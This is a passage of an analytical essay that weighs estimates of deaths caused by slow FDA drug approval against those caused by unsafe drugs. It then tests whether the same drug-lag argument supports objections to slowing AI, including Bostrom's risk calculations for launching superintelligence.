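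Wardell's comparison showed that Americans got fewer drugs, and got them later. It could not show how much of the fall in new drugs since the 1950s was due to American law, because new drugs had become rarer in Britain too. Grabowski and colleagues tackled this in 1978 by using Britain as a control. For each country, they divided the number of new chemical entities discovered and introduced there by the research spending of about five years earlier. This gave the number of new drugs per million dollars, in constant 1963 prices:

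| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

A new American drug cost about $4 million in research in 1960–61 and about $26 million in 1966–70. Research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen threefold anyway, as Britain's did, something specific to the United States halved it again.

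To estimate this more carefully, the economists assumed that without the 1962 amendments American productivity would have declined after 1960 at the British rate, about 15% a year in their basic model. They then measured how much further it had dropped. Depending on the version of the model, regulation had multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. They put this at more than a third of the total increase in cost. (The law's share of the *missing drugs*, estimated earlier, is larger because growing research budgets offset much of the worldwide decline.)

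Britain was an imperfect control because it tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies designed drugs to meet American requirements. Regulation therefore probably caused some of the British decline. The economists treated that decline as unrelated to regulation, so on this point their estimate of regulation's effect is too low.

Other problems could make the estimate too high. Under their method, anything else that made drug research harder in the United States but not in Britain would count as an effect of the amendments. They also counted a drug only once it went on sale in the country where it was discovered, so an American discovery that was available in Britain but still waiting for FDA approval did not count toward American productivity. Their result therefore includes some drug lag as well as drug loss.

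The figures after 1970 give their conclusion some extra support. Britain began requiring proof of efficacy in 1971, and its productivity then fell by more than half, while American productivity fell by about a quarter. The new law is unlikely to have caused the whole British decline so quickly, but the timing is what one would expect if such rules reduce productivity.

### Beta-blockers

The best-known deaths attributed to drug lag involve beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload by blocking the effects of adrenaline. Doctors use them for high blood pressure, irregular heartbeat and angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart). Some also help heart attack survivors avoid dying from another attack.

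Propranolol went on sale in Britain in 1965. It reached the United States about three years later, but the FDA approved it only for relatively minor uses. The agency did not approve it for angina until 1973, and by 1975 had still not approved it for high blood pressure. Practolol, oxprenolol and several newer beta-blockers were not available in the United States. For a time, American researchers had to stop large trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol because the drugs were suspected of causing tumors in one strain of mouse.

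Some American patients therefore needed a drug that was not on sale, while others needed their doctors to prescribe propranolol for a use the FDA had not approved. This was legal but left doctors more exposed if a patient sued.

Wardell reports in his 1979 article *Rx* that in 1977 FDA staff proposed requiring two American trials of a beta-blocker even if foreign trials had already shown it to be safe and effective. He objected that if a drug is known to prevent deaths, repeating the trial means letting some patients die to prove it again. This seems to be the strongest part of the case against the FDA, since the extra trials would have delayed the drug while adding little to what doctors knew.

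### Where the death figures come from

In the same article, Wardell estimated that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it "optimally" in heart attack patients. He did not show how he got this number. He noted that Sweden had approved another beta-blocker, alprenolol, for preventing such deaths three years earlier, and asked readers to consider the toll of failing to save 10,000 lives a year for that long.

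That makes 30,000 deaths, which is probably the source of the similar figure in Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard*. Pandolfi attributes the deaths to a three-year gap between British and American approval, but that gap was for propranolol in the 1960s, and Wardell was writing about Sweden in the late 1970s.

The larger figures start from an FDA estimate. According to *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (Williams, 2018), when the FDA approved the first beta-blocker for preventing second heart attacks, in 1981, it said the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. Williams concludes that as many as 100,000 people died waiting. He doesn't show his calculation, but 17,000 a year for just under six years comes to 100,000, and he dates wide European use to the mid-1970s, about six years before the FDA's approval.

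*How many people has the FDA killed today?* (2014), a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing In It, credits Lasagna with an estimate of 119,000 deaths over an eight-year delay. This is exactly seven times 17,000, so both figures may well have the same starting point. The post describes these as people who "might have been helped", which is weaker than saying the delay killed them.

All of these numbers rest on the same argument as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, that if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, then people died yesterday for lack of it. This is correct but incomplete, because the number of deaths depends on how many patients would have taken the drug and how much earlier the FDA could reasonably have approved it.

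The 100,000 figure is generous on both counts. "Up to 17,000" is a maximum, and doctors were slow to adopt beta-blockers. UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) reports that many heart attack survivors were still not getting them nearly two decades after approval. The starting date is early. When Wardell surveyed British specialists in the early 1970s, many said nobody knew whether beta-blockers improved the prognosis of angina patients. Sweden's approval of alprenolol, in about 1976, is a more defensible date to start blaming the FDA for waiting.

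At 10,000 to 17,000 lives a year, the total over five years would be 50,000 to 85,000 deaths if every suitable patient would otherwise have received the drug. If half would have, which is only a guess, the total would be roughly 25,000 to 43,000. It would be lower still if many doctors were already prescribing propranolol to these patients, or if the Swedish evidence was too weak to justify approval. A death toll in the tens of thousands is plausible, but 100,000 looks more like an upper limit than an estimate.

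### Practolol

Practolol became an awkward example for the FDA's critics. From 1974, British doctors reported that long-term use could cause rashes, severe eye damage and thickening of the lining of the abdomen, which could block the bowel. Some patients went blind, and some died. The manufacturer, ICI, withdrew the drug from general use in 1975, two years after Peltzman mentioned it to Nelson.

Defenders of the FDA could now point to a specific harm that Americans had avoided. Wardell and Lasagna had already granted that delay "acts as insurance" against dangers that other countries discover first, and practolol is a clear case. The delay protected Americans whether or not the FDA foresaw the injuries. Its known worry about the newer beta-blockers was tumors in mice, just as Kelsey's worry about thalidomide had begun with nerve damage. But this kind of insurance works only if another country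 uses the drug first, as Britain did with practolol, whose injuries were discovered in British patients.

More testing before sale might not have revealed these side effects either. Wardell and Lasagna calculated that researchers need about 300 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one in 100, and far more for rarer ones. They concluded that countries should monitor drugs more closely after approval. Yet even in Britain, whose monitoring system Wardell considered much better than the American one, practolol had been on sale for about four years before doctors recognized the pattern.

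In 1979, after practolol's injuries were known, Wardell still argued that its toxicity would be small and controllable compared with the lives it saved. He could be right about patients at high risk of a fatal heart attack, if his estimate of 10,000 lives was anywhere near correct. But most of those patients did not need practolol if another beta-blocker could protect them without the same injuries. With hindsight, the best policy would have been to approve a safer beta-blocker quickly and keep practolol for the few patients who could not take anything else, but in 1973 neither the FDA nor its critics knew enough to distinguish practolol from a safer beta-blocker.

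## Attempts since 1985 to count the deaths caused by slow approval

Beta-blockers were an unusually bad case, so nobody can infer from them how many deaths slow approval causes overall. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford University, tried to count the deaths from delay across all drugs. He agreed with Peltzman that the 1962 amendments probably did more harm than good, but he wanted to show this in lives rather than drug sales, because worthless medicines have often sold well.

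### Gieringer's count

Gieringer began with eleven diseases for which drugs had improved between 1950 and 1977. For each one, he took the fall in the US death rate, subtracted any decline already under way, and asked physicians and pharmacologists how much of the rest was due to drugs. He concluded that drugs introduced since 1950 had cut yearly deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people.

Spread over 27 years, in a population of about 200 million, that means each year of progress prevented another 3,700 to 7,600 deaths annually. If every drug had arrived a year later, each year's death toll would have been higher by that amount, which comes to 37,000–76,000 lives per decade. In the early 1980s the FDA was taking between 8 and 19 months to approve important new drugs. Scaling the figures to those times, Gieringer put the cost of delay at 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade. (The low end leaves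 out tuberculosis, because the main advance against it came before 1950.)

To estimate how many casualties caution had prevented, Gieringer listed the drug accidents of 1950–80 that killed or disabled at least 100 people. Most of the casualties came from thalidomide, the British asthma inhalers, and clioquinol, a diarrhea drug that crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan. At the accident rate of other developed countries, the United States would have had roughly 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more injuries over the thirty years. He allowed for 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

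His comparison was fairly generous to the FDA. Most of those casualties were injuries, yet he set them against deaths. He also counted accidents that the agency had done little to prevent, such as those caused by clioquinol, which was already on sale in the United States. He thought the FDA had been lucky even with thalidomide, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the birth defects.

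Gieringer's estimate of the lives lost to delay is much less certain. High blood pressure and stroke account for more than 70% of his total, so it depends largely on the benefits of blood pressure drugs. He checked the experts' guesses against surveys of how many people took these drugs and got similar results, which supports his estimate of how many lives the drugs saved. But the same surveys undermine his assumption that a year's delay in approval postpones all the later benefits by a year. In 1960–62 only about 12% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control. The share reached 45% or more after a public education campaign in the early 1970s, over a decade after the FDA had approved the first of the drugs. Approving them a year earlier would probably not have brought the campaign forward.

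Gieringer admitted that this could make his estimate too high. If only a quarter of each delay had affected patients, delay would have caused 5,000 to 30,000 deaths per decade, and the low end would be no higher than the number of casualties he thought caution had avoided. Drugs approved before 1962 also accounted for most of the lives saved in his estimate. His figure is therefore a projection of the deaths delay would cause if later drugs were as valuable as those of the 1950s, not a count of people the 1962 law had killed.

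His comparison also uses two different baselines. He measured the benefits of caution against countries with looser regulators, but counted the FDA's entire review time as delay, as if the alternative were no review at all. This makes little difference to his estimate. He cites congressional auditors who found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States, and using that gap gives roughly 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost per decade. The mismatch matters more for his proposal to let companies sell unapproved drugs with a warning label. No country on his list of accidents had tried that, so his casualty figures are a poor guide to what would happen.

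### User fees and Vioxx

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies agreed to pay the FDA fees and the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), reviews took more than 29 months on average when the law passed, and the median is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 for a priority one. The Chamber also credits the law with ending the drug lag. It says 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first in 1992, while about 70% are now approved first in the United States. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the law before it expires in September 2027.

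Faster reviews probably explain only part of that reversal. Brown University School of Public Health's *Timing is everything* (2026) describes a study which found that a company's application date matters more than review speed in determining which country gets a drug first. Companies have good reason to apply early where they can charge high prices.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated what the faster reviews were worth. Like Peltzman, they used sales to value the drugs. They found that the law gained consumers $7–20 billion and drug companies $7–11 billion, a combined $14–31 billion, which they converted into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years (a life-year is one more year of life for one person). Drugs approved under the law and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years, by their estimate.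 They called this an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

Nobody observed the life-years gained. The totals match the dollar value of patients' benefits plus company profits, divided by $100,000 per life-year. Leaving out the profits reduces the gain to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years. Philipson and Sun valued the loss of safety at $5.6–16.6 billion, which implies a value between $100,000 and $300,000 per life-year. At $300,000, the patients' gain is equivalent to only about 23,000 to 67,000 life-years, which is close to the supposed maximum loss.

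That maximum is far too low if the best-known estimate of the harm from Vioxx is even roughly right. Merck sold Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, from 1999 until 2004, then withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to it, based on reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. Such reports can miss deaths because older people often have heart attacks anyway, and a doctor may never suspect the painkiller.

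David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues avoided this problem by comparing members of a large Californian health plan who took Vioxx with members who took similar painkillers. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those were fatal, as their data suggested, the drug killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people. Philipson and colleagues had assumed that each such death meant the loss of about 16 years of life, which puts the total at 600,000 to 1 million life-years. This is more than ten times their upper bound for all withdrawn drugs combined and at least about twice their highest estimate of the life-years gained from the law.

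An FDA official objected that the estimated Vioxx deaths were not real deaths, only the output of a model with many assumptions. That is fair, but it applies equally to the deaths attributed to drug lag. Vioxx's victims were about as hard to identify as the people in the invisible graveyard, because they too died of a common illness. Gieringer's list of accidents would have missed most of them, as would the complaints and lawsuits that are supposed to correct mistaken approvals.

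Vioxx shows that the harm from one popular drug can outweigh years of gains from faster approval, so an estimate that gets that drug wrong is of little use. It does not prove that the user-fee law did more harm than good, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx after a slower review too. In that case, the law would be responsible only for the harm done in the extra months the drug was on sale.

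### Whether deadlines made approvals less safe

Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues (2012), looked for a more direct link between haste and harm by comparing the dates of FDA approvals with the deadlines for those decisions. Approvals piled up shortly before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then were more likely to later receive a safety alert or a severe warning, or to be withdrawn from the market.

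FDA economists have disputed this work for years. Carpenter had to correct an earlier version in 2008, though the link held up, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 paper still contained several clear data errors and omitted obvious confounding variables. Because withdrawals are rare, misclassifying a few drugs could change the result.

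The difficulty of the applications is a plausible confounder. Reviewers can presumably decide the easy ones early, so the drugs still under review near the deadline may be those with the most doubtful evidence. Such drugs would have had more safety problems even if reviewers had not rushed. Carpenter's finding is some reason to worry about fixed deadlines, but little reason to oppose speeding up reviews by hiring more reviewers, which the fees also paid for.

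### A different standard for each disease

The studies so far mostly assessed whether the FDA was too strict or too lenient overall, but it could easily be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo tried to calculate how strict it should be for each disease. They published a final version with Leah Isakov in 2019.

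By convention, a drug passes a trial only if its results are so good that a useless drug would do as well by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. This threshold is the same for a fatal cancer as for a rash. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat replaced it with whatever threshold does patients the least expected harm. Leaving out the patients in the trial itself, the quantity to minimize is roughly:

*(share of candidates that are useless × chance of approving a useless one × harm from approving it) + (share that are good × chance of rejecting a good one × harm from rejecting it)*

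The harm from approving a useless drug depends on its side effects, while the harm from rejecting a good one depends on how bad the disease is, as measured by international data on the burden of disease.

Suppose companies test 200 useless drugs and 200 good ones, in trials large enough that 90% of the good drugs pass at the usual threshold. Suppose also that, for a deadly disease, each useless drug approved does 10 units of harm to patients' health and each good drug rejected does 100. For a mild disease, the two numbers are swapped, because patients have little to gain from a cure and a lot to lose from a toxic drug.

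| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Total harm, deadly disease | Total harm, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 36 | 3,620 | 560 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 20 | 2,050 | 700 |
| 25% | 50 | 1 | 600 | 5,010 |

The usual threshold is much too strict for the deadly disease and somewhat too lenient for the mild one. The published results have the same pattern. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which the analysis treats as having no existing therapy, the best threshold is between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which most patients survive for years, it is between 1.2% and 1.5%.

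These thresholds depend on what share of the drugs that companies test work. If only one in five of the 400 drugs in the example were good, a 25% threshold for the deadly disease would lead to only slightly less total harm than a 2.5% threshold (840 against 880), and a 10% threshold would lead to less than either. Useless drugs can also do harm beyond their side effects, such as costing patients money or making it harder to recruit them for trials of something better. The case for a looser standard for deadly diseases seems strong, but the case for a threshold as high as 25% seems weaker.

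Jake Seliger had cancer of the tongue. It came back in April 2023, surgeons removed his tongue the next month, and by July the cancer had returned again. He later got an experimental drug through a clinical trial, and it halted his tumors for a time. He believed that he might have kept his tongue if the FDA had approved the drug earlier. His wife, Bess Stillman, saw their memo published after his death. *Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information* (Seliger and Stillman, 2025) cites the threshold analysis and proposes letting companies sell drugs for fatal diseases after initial safety studies.

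Seliger had very little to lose from a drug that might not work, and the 2.5% threshold doesn't account for that. But the proposal goes further than the analysis supports. Even at a 25% threshold, a company has to run a trial that could show its drug to be useless, and three-quarters of useless drugs fail it.

The FDA has already moved some way in this direction. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), from ICER, an institute that assesses the value of medicines, explains that the agency can approve a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 onward new drugs were most often approved on the basis of one study. This is a big change compared with requiring two independent trials, because a useless drug has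 a 2.5% chance of passing one trial but only about a 0.06% chance of passing both. Kaplan worries that the evidence has become too weak, and the threshold analysis somewhat supports that worry for drugs against mild diseases.

### Generics and the Covid-19 vaccines

Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited*, whose final version was published in 2022, used two recent policy changes to update the 1973 study. The first was about generic drugs, the copies that other companies can sell once a patent expires. In 2017 Congress renewed a separate user-fee law for generics, and the barriers to making them came down. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper copies make inventing a new drug less profitable, but Mulligan estimated that consumers gained more from the competition than they lost from reduced innovation. His estimate of the loss is less reliable than his estimate of the gain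 because it depends on modeling drugs that will never be developed.

The second was the quick approval of the Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Mulligan concluded that its net benefits were unprecedented, because the vaccines improved health and also changed the course of the economy. This is hard to dispute, since when thousands of people are dying every day and a vaccine works well, even a few weeks of delay can lead to many preventable deaths.

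The Covid-19 vaccines are a poor guide to what would happen if the FDA relaxed its standards for ordinary drugs, because the first manufacturers still had to run controlled trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Those trials finished in months because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it. Governments had also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Money cannot speed up a trial in the same way if researchers have to wait five years to see who has a heart attack.

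Mulligan's point about unproven substitutes applies to medicines too, because many patients try untested treatments while they wait for approval. But fast approval does not always solve that problem, because a regulator in a hurry can endorse an untested treatment itself. In March 2020 the FDA authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for emergency use against Covid-19, on very thin evidence. It revoked the authorization in June, by which time a large trial had found no benefit.

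### The $10 trillion estimate

In 2026 Tomas Philipson, who led the user-fee study and is a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, produced a far larger figure. He wrote in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* (2026), that cutting one year from the development of drugs and medical devices would be worth about $10 trillion, and cutting up to six years as much as $49 trillion. The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention* (2026) gives a wider range for the same report, $4–61 trillion. Unleash Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group where Philipson is a senior fellow, published the report.

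The method is again based on consumer surplus. Philipson gives the example of a toothbrush that costs $5 when you would pay $100 for a year of brushing your teeth, a ratio of 20. He puts the ratio for medical products at around 15 and uses it to convert spending on them into the gain to consumers. With a ratio of 5, that gain would be about a third as large.

ICER estimates that the US spent $723 billion on prescription drugs in 2023. If the drugs are worth fifteen times what they cost, all the prescription drugs Americans take in a year are worth about $11 trillion, roughly the same as the $10 trillion estimate for a single year's acceleration. Faster approval cannot add to the value of drugs already on sale, so the $10 trillion must come from products that do not exist yet, probably over a long period, and nobody knows how good those will be.

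Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026) also claims that faster approval could save Americans hundreds of millions of years of life, and partly credits the study for a new FDA policy. At $100,000 per life-year, $10 trillion is 100 million life-years, or about three and a half months for every American. That is a lot to gain from one year's acceleration, since US life expectancy rose by only about two months a year from all causes combined between 1950 and 2000. The claim might still be right if it includes future generations or better quality of life, but it should not be read as a forecast of deaths avoided.

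It is also unclear where the extra year would come from. Philipson told Fox News (*New paper urges Warp Speed-style overhaul to get lifesaving medicines to patients*) that the process takes about a decade, most of it spent on trials of effectiveness. The FDA's own review now takes a year or less, so most of the saving would have to come from the trials. Companies might save some of that time without reducing the evidence if they could recruit patients faster or overlap the stages. Saving the rest would mean approving drugs on less evidence, and the $10 trillion would then have to be weighed against the harm from another drug like Vioxx.

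None of these totals is reliable enough to quote as the death toll of slow approval, and they cannot be averaged because they measure different delays in different units. Still, delay has very likely killed people. It causes the most deaths when a drug works well against a deadly disease, no good substitute exists, and doctors would start prescribing it at once. Many new drugs don't meet all three conditions, and delaying one of them by a year may cause few deaths or none.

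## The argument that slowing AI would cost lives in the same way

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that allowing a death that a blocked AI would have prevented "is a form of murder" (Jones, *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, 2023). He did not estimate how many people would die. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has money at stake.

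Andreessen's use of "murder" is hard to defend, because the word normally means killing on purpose and most people who want to slow AI are trying to prevent deaths. By his standard, an FDA official who asked for one more trial would be a murderer whenever the drug turned out to save lives. But he exaggerates a reasonable point, that a government that forbids a treatment is more than a bystander. Similarly, someone who blocks an ambulance is partly responsible if the patient dies of a heart attack.

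### The argument step by step

Without the accusation, the argument has four premises:

1. People are dying now of conditions that AI could help doctors prevent, detect or cure.
2. Slowing AI postpones that help, so some people die who would otherwise have lived.
3. These deaths are as real as the deaths an AI accident would cause.
4. Nobody can name the victims, because they die of ordinary illnesses, so their deaths go uncounted.

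This is the drug-lag argument with AI in place of a drug. If the premises are true, delay leads to deaths, and people probably give those deaths too little weight. It does not follow that the deaths outweigh the risk that the delay is meant to reduce, because none of the premises concerns how dangerous AI is. Showing that would require comparing the deaths from waiting with the deaths from going ahead.

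People who oppose slowing AI often treat the claim that a slowdown would cost lives as if it proved that a slowdown would be wrong. Andreessen said that a slowdown would cost lives and then called it murder, as if no reduction in risk could justify it. But a person can accept that a slowdown would cost lives and still favor it, just as many who want drugs tested can accept that trials cost lives too.

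### Hospital tools and future cures

The best evidence that delay harms patients comes from tools that hospitals already use, and Newton (2026) relies on these tools in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*. Newton runs a company that assembles patients' medical histories from the different places that have treated them, so the article is partly about Newton's own industry. It appeared in *Medical Economics* in November 2026, after several technology executives had called for AI to slow down and President Trump had called their warnings a hoax. Newton complained that neither side had addressed what happens to patients in the meantime.

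One of Newton's examples is a warning system for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Johns Hopkins researchers used it to monitor 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, the death rate from sepsis was 18.7% lower. However, this compares fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without the software. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to get a fast response, so some of the difference may come from differences between the patients themselves.

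The other example is stronger. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, without more false alarms. This is good evidence that AI helps radiologists find tumors, but finding more tumors may not prevent deaths in the same proportion. Gommers and colleagues reported the trial's full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They found 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

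Newton also cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, and calls this the baseline that a slowdown would protect. A slowdown could account for only a small part of this harm, because no software would prevent all of these errors and slowing the development of new AI need not take away the tools doctors already have.

Newton partly concedes this. The executives had warned that the systems their own companies build might one day escape human control. Newton asks them to say so if they want to slow only frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, and to write an exemption for medicine. The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI, most of which do narrow jobs such as spotting strokes on scans. A clear exemption would prevent most of the harm Newton describes.

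Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, gives a reason to think that exempting medical AI from a slowdown would not be enough. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, will do much less for human health than general-purpose AI agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He argues that medical progress depends on much more than research. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI machines, because the machines depended on other industries that did not exist yet, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He therefore doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse aging. He also thinks general-purpose agents are risky for the same reason they are useful,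 so nobody can remove the danger and keep all of the benefit.

If Barnett is right, a slowdown could do far more harm than anything Newton's article describes, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The tools that researchers have tested on patients would probably remain available if frontier models were slowed. The cures that a slowdown might postpone do not exist yet, so nobody can test them. Newton writes that a thought experiment should not outrank a randomized trial. That is a fair criticism of some warnings of disaster, but it also applies to a future cure for aging, which is still a thought experiment.

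The drug comparison fits most closely when a government proposes to require approval of AI models before release. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was considering requiring that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, like a drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply published soon afterward, cites the beta-blocker delays and the invisible graveyard. It says the FDA did not approve propranolol for angina until 1978, five years too late. Its main addition to the drug argument is that delaying a model could do more damage than delaying a drug, because people use general-purpose models for almost everything, including drug discovery.

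According to the same reply, AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, while a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. The FDA's own review takes up only a small part of those years, so the comparison overstates the case against an "FDA for AI". But a year-long review would still use up most of a typical model's life.

The comparison is weakest at the second premise. When the FDA delays a finished drug, patients go without a treatment that a doctor could have prescribed the next day. A government that delays an AI model withholds a tool from researchers, and any treatment they would have found with it still has to go through trials. A year's delay in AI could therefore delay treatments by much less than a year.

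### Whether people neglect the cost

It is harder to show that people neglect the harm from slowing AI than it was to show that they neglected drug lag in the early 1970s. Wardell's survey found that American doctors had not heard of most of the drugs they were missing. Anyone who follows the debate about AI has heard the claim that it will cure diseases. *Washington Should Let America’s AI Flourish*, a 2026 post in Vance Ginn's newsletter, uses examples much like Newton's to argue that "delay is not neutral", which was a familiar point by then.

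In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) writes that the sophisticated position among the people she talks to is to worry a lot about over-regulation. Grace, who researches the risks of AI, thinks they have it backwards, because the stakes of regulating too little seem vastly larger to her. Her account is evidence that people who think about AI policy for a living do not neglect the risk of over-regulation, but it is little evidence about voters or legislators.

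Even people who know the drug-lag argument well do not always think first of the deaths. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, summed up his objections to a proposed pause in *By Pausing AI, We’d Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023) by saying that it would politicize AI, damage national security and could drive talent out of American companies. In June 2026, Philipson was still applying the argument to drug regulation. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* reports his warning that China's faster trials could draw investment away from the United States.

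Governments can also give little weight to a harm that is well known. Friedman publicized Peltzman's findings in 1973, but the FDA's reviews were still very slow six years later. Newton's complaint could therefore be right about governments even if it is wrong about the debate. But if governments do ignore the harm of delay, the remedy is to count it, and they could still find that the risk from AI looks larger.

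### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most rigorous attempt to compare the two, in a paper about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Marginal Revolution, the drug-lag economists' blog, helped to circulate the paper by reprinting its abstract without comment in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*.

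*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die on the operating table, but without the operation the small daily risk of death adds up, and the patient probably has only months to live. If the surgery works, the patient gets many more years in better health. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but a roulette player could put the gun down and be safe. Bostrom argues that humanity has no such option, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

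He begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

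Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than the 40 they would have without it as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Bostrom also lets life after a successful launch be better as well as longer. If each year is twice as good, it counts double. The highest acceptable risks are then:

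| Average years left after a successful launch | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the highest acceptable risk depends on how much longer people would live. If quality of life stays the same, that risk is the number of years gained divided by the sum of 40 and the years gained. An average gain of four and a half years would justify a 10% risk, and a gain of one year would justify only about 2.4%. Sepsis alerts and better mammograms are unlikely to add even a year to the average life, so Newton's examples could not justify much risk of catastrophe. Superintelligence would have to slow or reverse aging, or greatly improve life in other ways, to justify a large risk.

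The test also treats a year of life in the 30th century as equal to a year of life now, though many people care less about the distant future. Suppose each year counts 3% less than the one before, which is the middle rate in Bostrom's later models. The 40 expected years are then worth about 18.2 years of life now, and the 1,400 are worth only about 32.6. The limit falls from 97% to about 44%. The tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are consistent with this. At that rate, if waiting would not make AI any safer and life afterward would be no better, it is best to launch immediately at a 20% risk and never at a 50% risk.

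The limits also depend on attitudes to risk. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, though it is a fair bet under the simple test. In a later model he uses a moderate degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. Without discounting, this lowers the limits in the launch-or-never test from 97% to about 93% and from 33% to about 26%, and greater risk aversion would lower them further.

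Economists have found the same sensitivity. Bostrom summarizes a 2024 paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones about how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. When Jones let AI reduce death rates as well as raise incomes, a much larger total risk became acceptable. So the case for taking a large risk on AI seems to depend far more on longer lives than on greater wealth.

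An average also hides a conflict between people. If a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. Bostrom recognizes this and says that old, sick or poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch.

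Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, his largest omission, so human extinction is no worse in his model than the deaths of everyone alive today. If future generations count too, extinction also prevents all of their lives. In earlier work, he found that even a very long delay could be worth it in that case if it made extinction less likely. He also sets aside more exotic questions, such as whether AI systems might have moral status. The forum version opens with a warning that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

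He seems unsure how strongly to put his conclusion. In one version of the paper he calls it "clear" that people alive today can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls it "plausible". The weaker word is easier to defend, because the limit changes a lot with the assumptions.

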